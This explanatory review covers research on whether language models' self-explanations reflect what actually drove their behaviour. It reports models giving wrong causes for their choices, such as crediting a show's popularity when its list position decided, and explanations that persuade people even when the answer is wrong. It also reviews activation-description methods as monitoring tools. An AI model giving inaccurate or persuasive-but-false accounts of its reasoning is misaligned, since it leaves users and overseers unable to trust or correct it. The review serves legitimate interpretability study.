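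Levy and colleagues see a fundamental gap between how people read such text and how models use it. But their test is severe, because deleting one sentence at a time cannot reveal reliance on information that appears twice. The problem itself states that the sprints are 60 metres long, so the model could still get the number from there after the researchers deleted the sentence that repeated it. Someone who picked that sentence may have been right that the model used the number and wrong only about what would happen without the sentence.

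However, a person who wants to edit the reasoning cares about what happens after the change. Alice could rewrite the step that looks decisive and find that the model behaves as it did before.

A model can also give the wrong cause for its choice in its reasoning. Karvonen and colleagues describe a model that had to choose two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It chose *Phineas and Ferb* in all 30 responses, and mentioned in its reasoning that the show had been a big hit. The show was first on the list. When the researchers moved it to the end, the model chose it only 4 times out of 30.

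### Surprises in ordinary conversations

No comparable study seems to exist for the self-explanations of models released since Mayne and colleagues ran their tests. The closest is by Karvonen and colleagues, from August 2026. Newer models such as Claude Opus 4.8 made the predictions in that study, but the models that explained themselves were open Qwen models.

The researchers drew mainly on real conversations between users and chatbots. An AI agent looked for surprising responses, changed the prompt in ways that might matter, and measured how often the behaviour still occurred. For example, a user had asked the model Gemma 3 to explain some code that contained this function:

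randomNum(max, min) = (a random whole number from 0 to max − 1) + min

With "max" set to 10 and "min" set to 2, the function returns numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma 3 gave the range as 2 to 9, and got it wrong in 26 of 30 responses. When the agent renamed "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the error in only 1 of 30. The original names had misled it, since "max" was not the maximum.

The predictors read a conversation and judged whether a particular change to the prompt would change the model's behaviour. They did no better when they also read the model's own explanation. This held for both Qwen models and for five predictors of very different strength.

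Karvonen and colleagues suggest that their results differ from Mayne and colleagues' because the tasks differ. A model that diagnoses patients can go through the few facts in the record, but one that misreads code because of a variable's name would have to detect its own mistake to explain it. Alice's mail falls somewhere in between, because the model chooses from a few folders, as in the diagnosis task, but a message can contain any number of details that might influence the choice.

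The researchers also trained the models on thousands of explanations that the agent had confirmed by experiment. The trained models' explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because the models confidently named specific causes that were often wrong. Training worked better when the models learned to answer only yes or no to whether a change would matter. They then did about as well as Claude Opus 4.8 reading the same conversations.

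These prompt changes are close to the corrections Alice would make herself, since she repairs a language model by rewording its prompt. As Karvonen and colleagues point out, anyone who can run the model can try a change and see what happens. An explanation would still save Alice time if she could tell from it which change to try first.

Training can also reduce a mismatch between explanation and behaviour by changing either one or both. In the case of the four men, GPT-5.2's explanation could have cited gender as an influence, or its behaviour could have stopped depending on gender. *Self-CTRL* (2026) applies this idea to models' stated principles for refusing harmful requests. Training the explanations made behaviour easier to predict, training the behaviour made the model safer, and mixing the two gave the best combination of predictability and safety.

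### Putting a model's internal state into words

Some researchers use a second language model to describe the first model's activations in words, rather than relying on the first model's own explanation. Activations are the numbers inside the network while it processes a text. The description might reveal something the first model did not write down, or it might just repeat what was in the text.

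*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) tested this with questions such as which currency a country uses. With Llama 3, the better of two description methods gave the right answer 64% of the time, the same as a model that saw only the original text and no activations. With Ministral, the text alone did better, at 68% against 61%. The researchers could also reconstruct much of the original text from the activations, so a describing model might be answering from the text indirectly.

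To separate the two models' knowledge, Li and colleagues invented people with made-up countries, foods and games, and trained only the first model on these people's biographies. The second model's descriptions of the first contained none of these facts, though they should have contained some if they reflected what the first model had learned. The researchers then trained only the describing model on such biographies. Its descriptions of the first model now gave the correct facts from the biographies 12% to 50% of the time, although the first model had never seen them. Some of these were probably lucky guesses, since each question had at most ten possible answers.

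These were small models and early methods, but Karvonen and colleagues got a similar result with newer ones. They gave their predictors three tools for reading activations, including one that writes free-text descriptions, and none of them helped. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.814 without tools and 0.808 with the descriptions, while Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 0.793 to 0.654. The descriptions usually mentioned both the detail that mattered and the behaviour it caused, but explicitly connected the two in only 0.6% of the cases where a connection existed.

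### Judging an explanation by what people can do with it

Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Plausible to Actionable* that researchers should also judge self-explanations by whether they help people make better decisions and act on them. They still consider faithfulness necessary, since nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation. But a faithful one may be too technical for the person who needs it.

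They propose three uses for language models. A model could translate the output of other explanation methods into plain words, with a check that it adds nothing false. It could present arguments for a person to weigh, for instance by giving a doctor the evidence for and against several diagnoses and letting the doctor choose. Several models could also argue for different views so that people consider more possibilities. In the last two uses, an argument can help even if it doesn't describe how the model reached its answer.

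That works for a doctor, who is deciding about a patient. But Alice is deciding how to correct the model, so she needs to know why it did what it did, and a good argument for putting Bob's note in "project" isn't enough.

Herrewijnen and colleagues also doubt the usual tests of faithfulness. Language models can give different answers to the same question and react to changes as small as a missing comma, so a changed answer may not mean the reason has changed. Later tests partly address this problem. Mayne and colleagues used real records instead of artificial edits, and Karvonen and colleagues sampled 30 responses to each prompt and removed cases where the behaviour shifted for no apparent reason.

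Some research that Herrewijnen and colleagues cite gives reason for caution about their proposal. Studies by Palta and colleagues and by Fan and colleagues found that people often consider a self-explanation persuasive even when the model's answer is wrong. Ajwani and colleagues call this adversarial helpfulness. An explanation can therefore prompt people to act while making their decisions worse.

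To detect such harm, researchers could compare decisions people make with and without explanations and count, among other things, how often people wrongly overrule the model. Herrewijnen and colleagues suggest such experiments in a position paper but report none.
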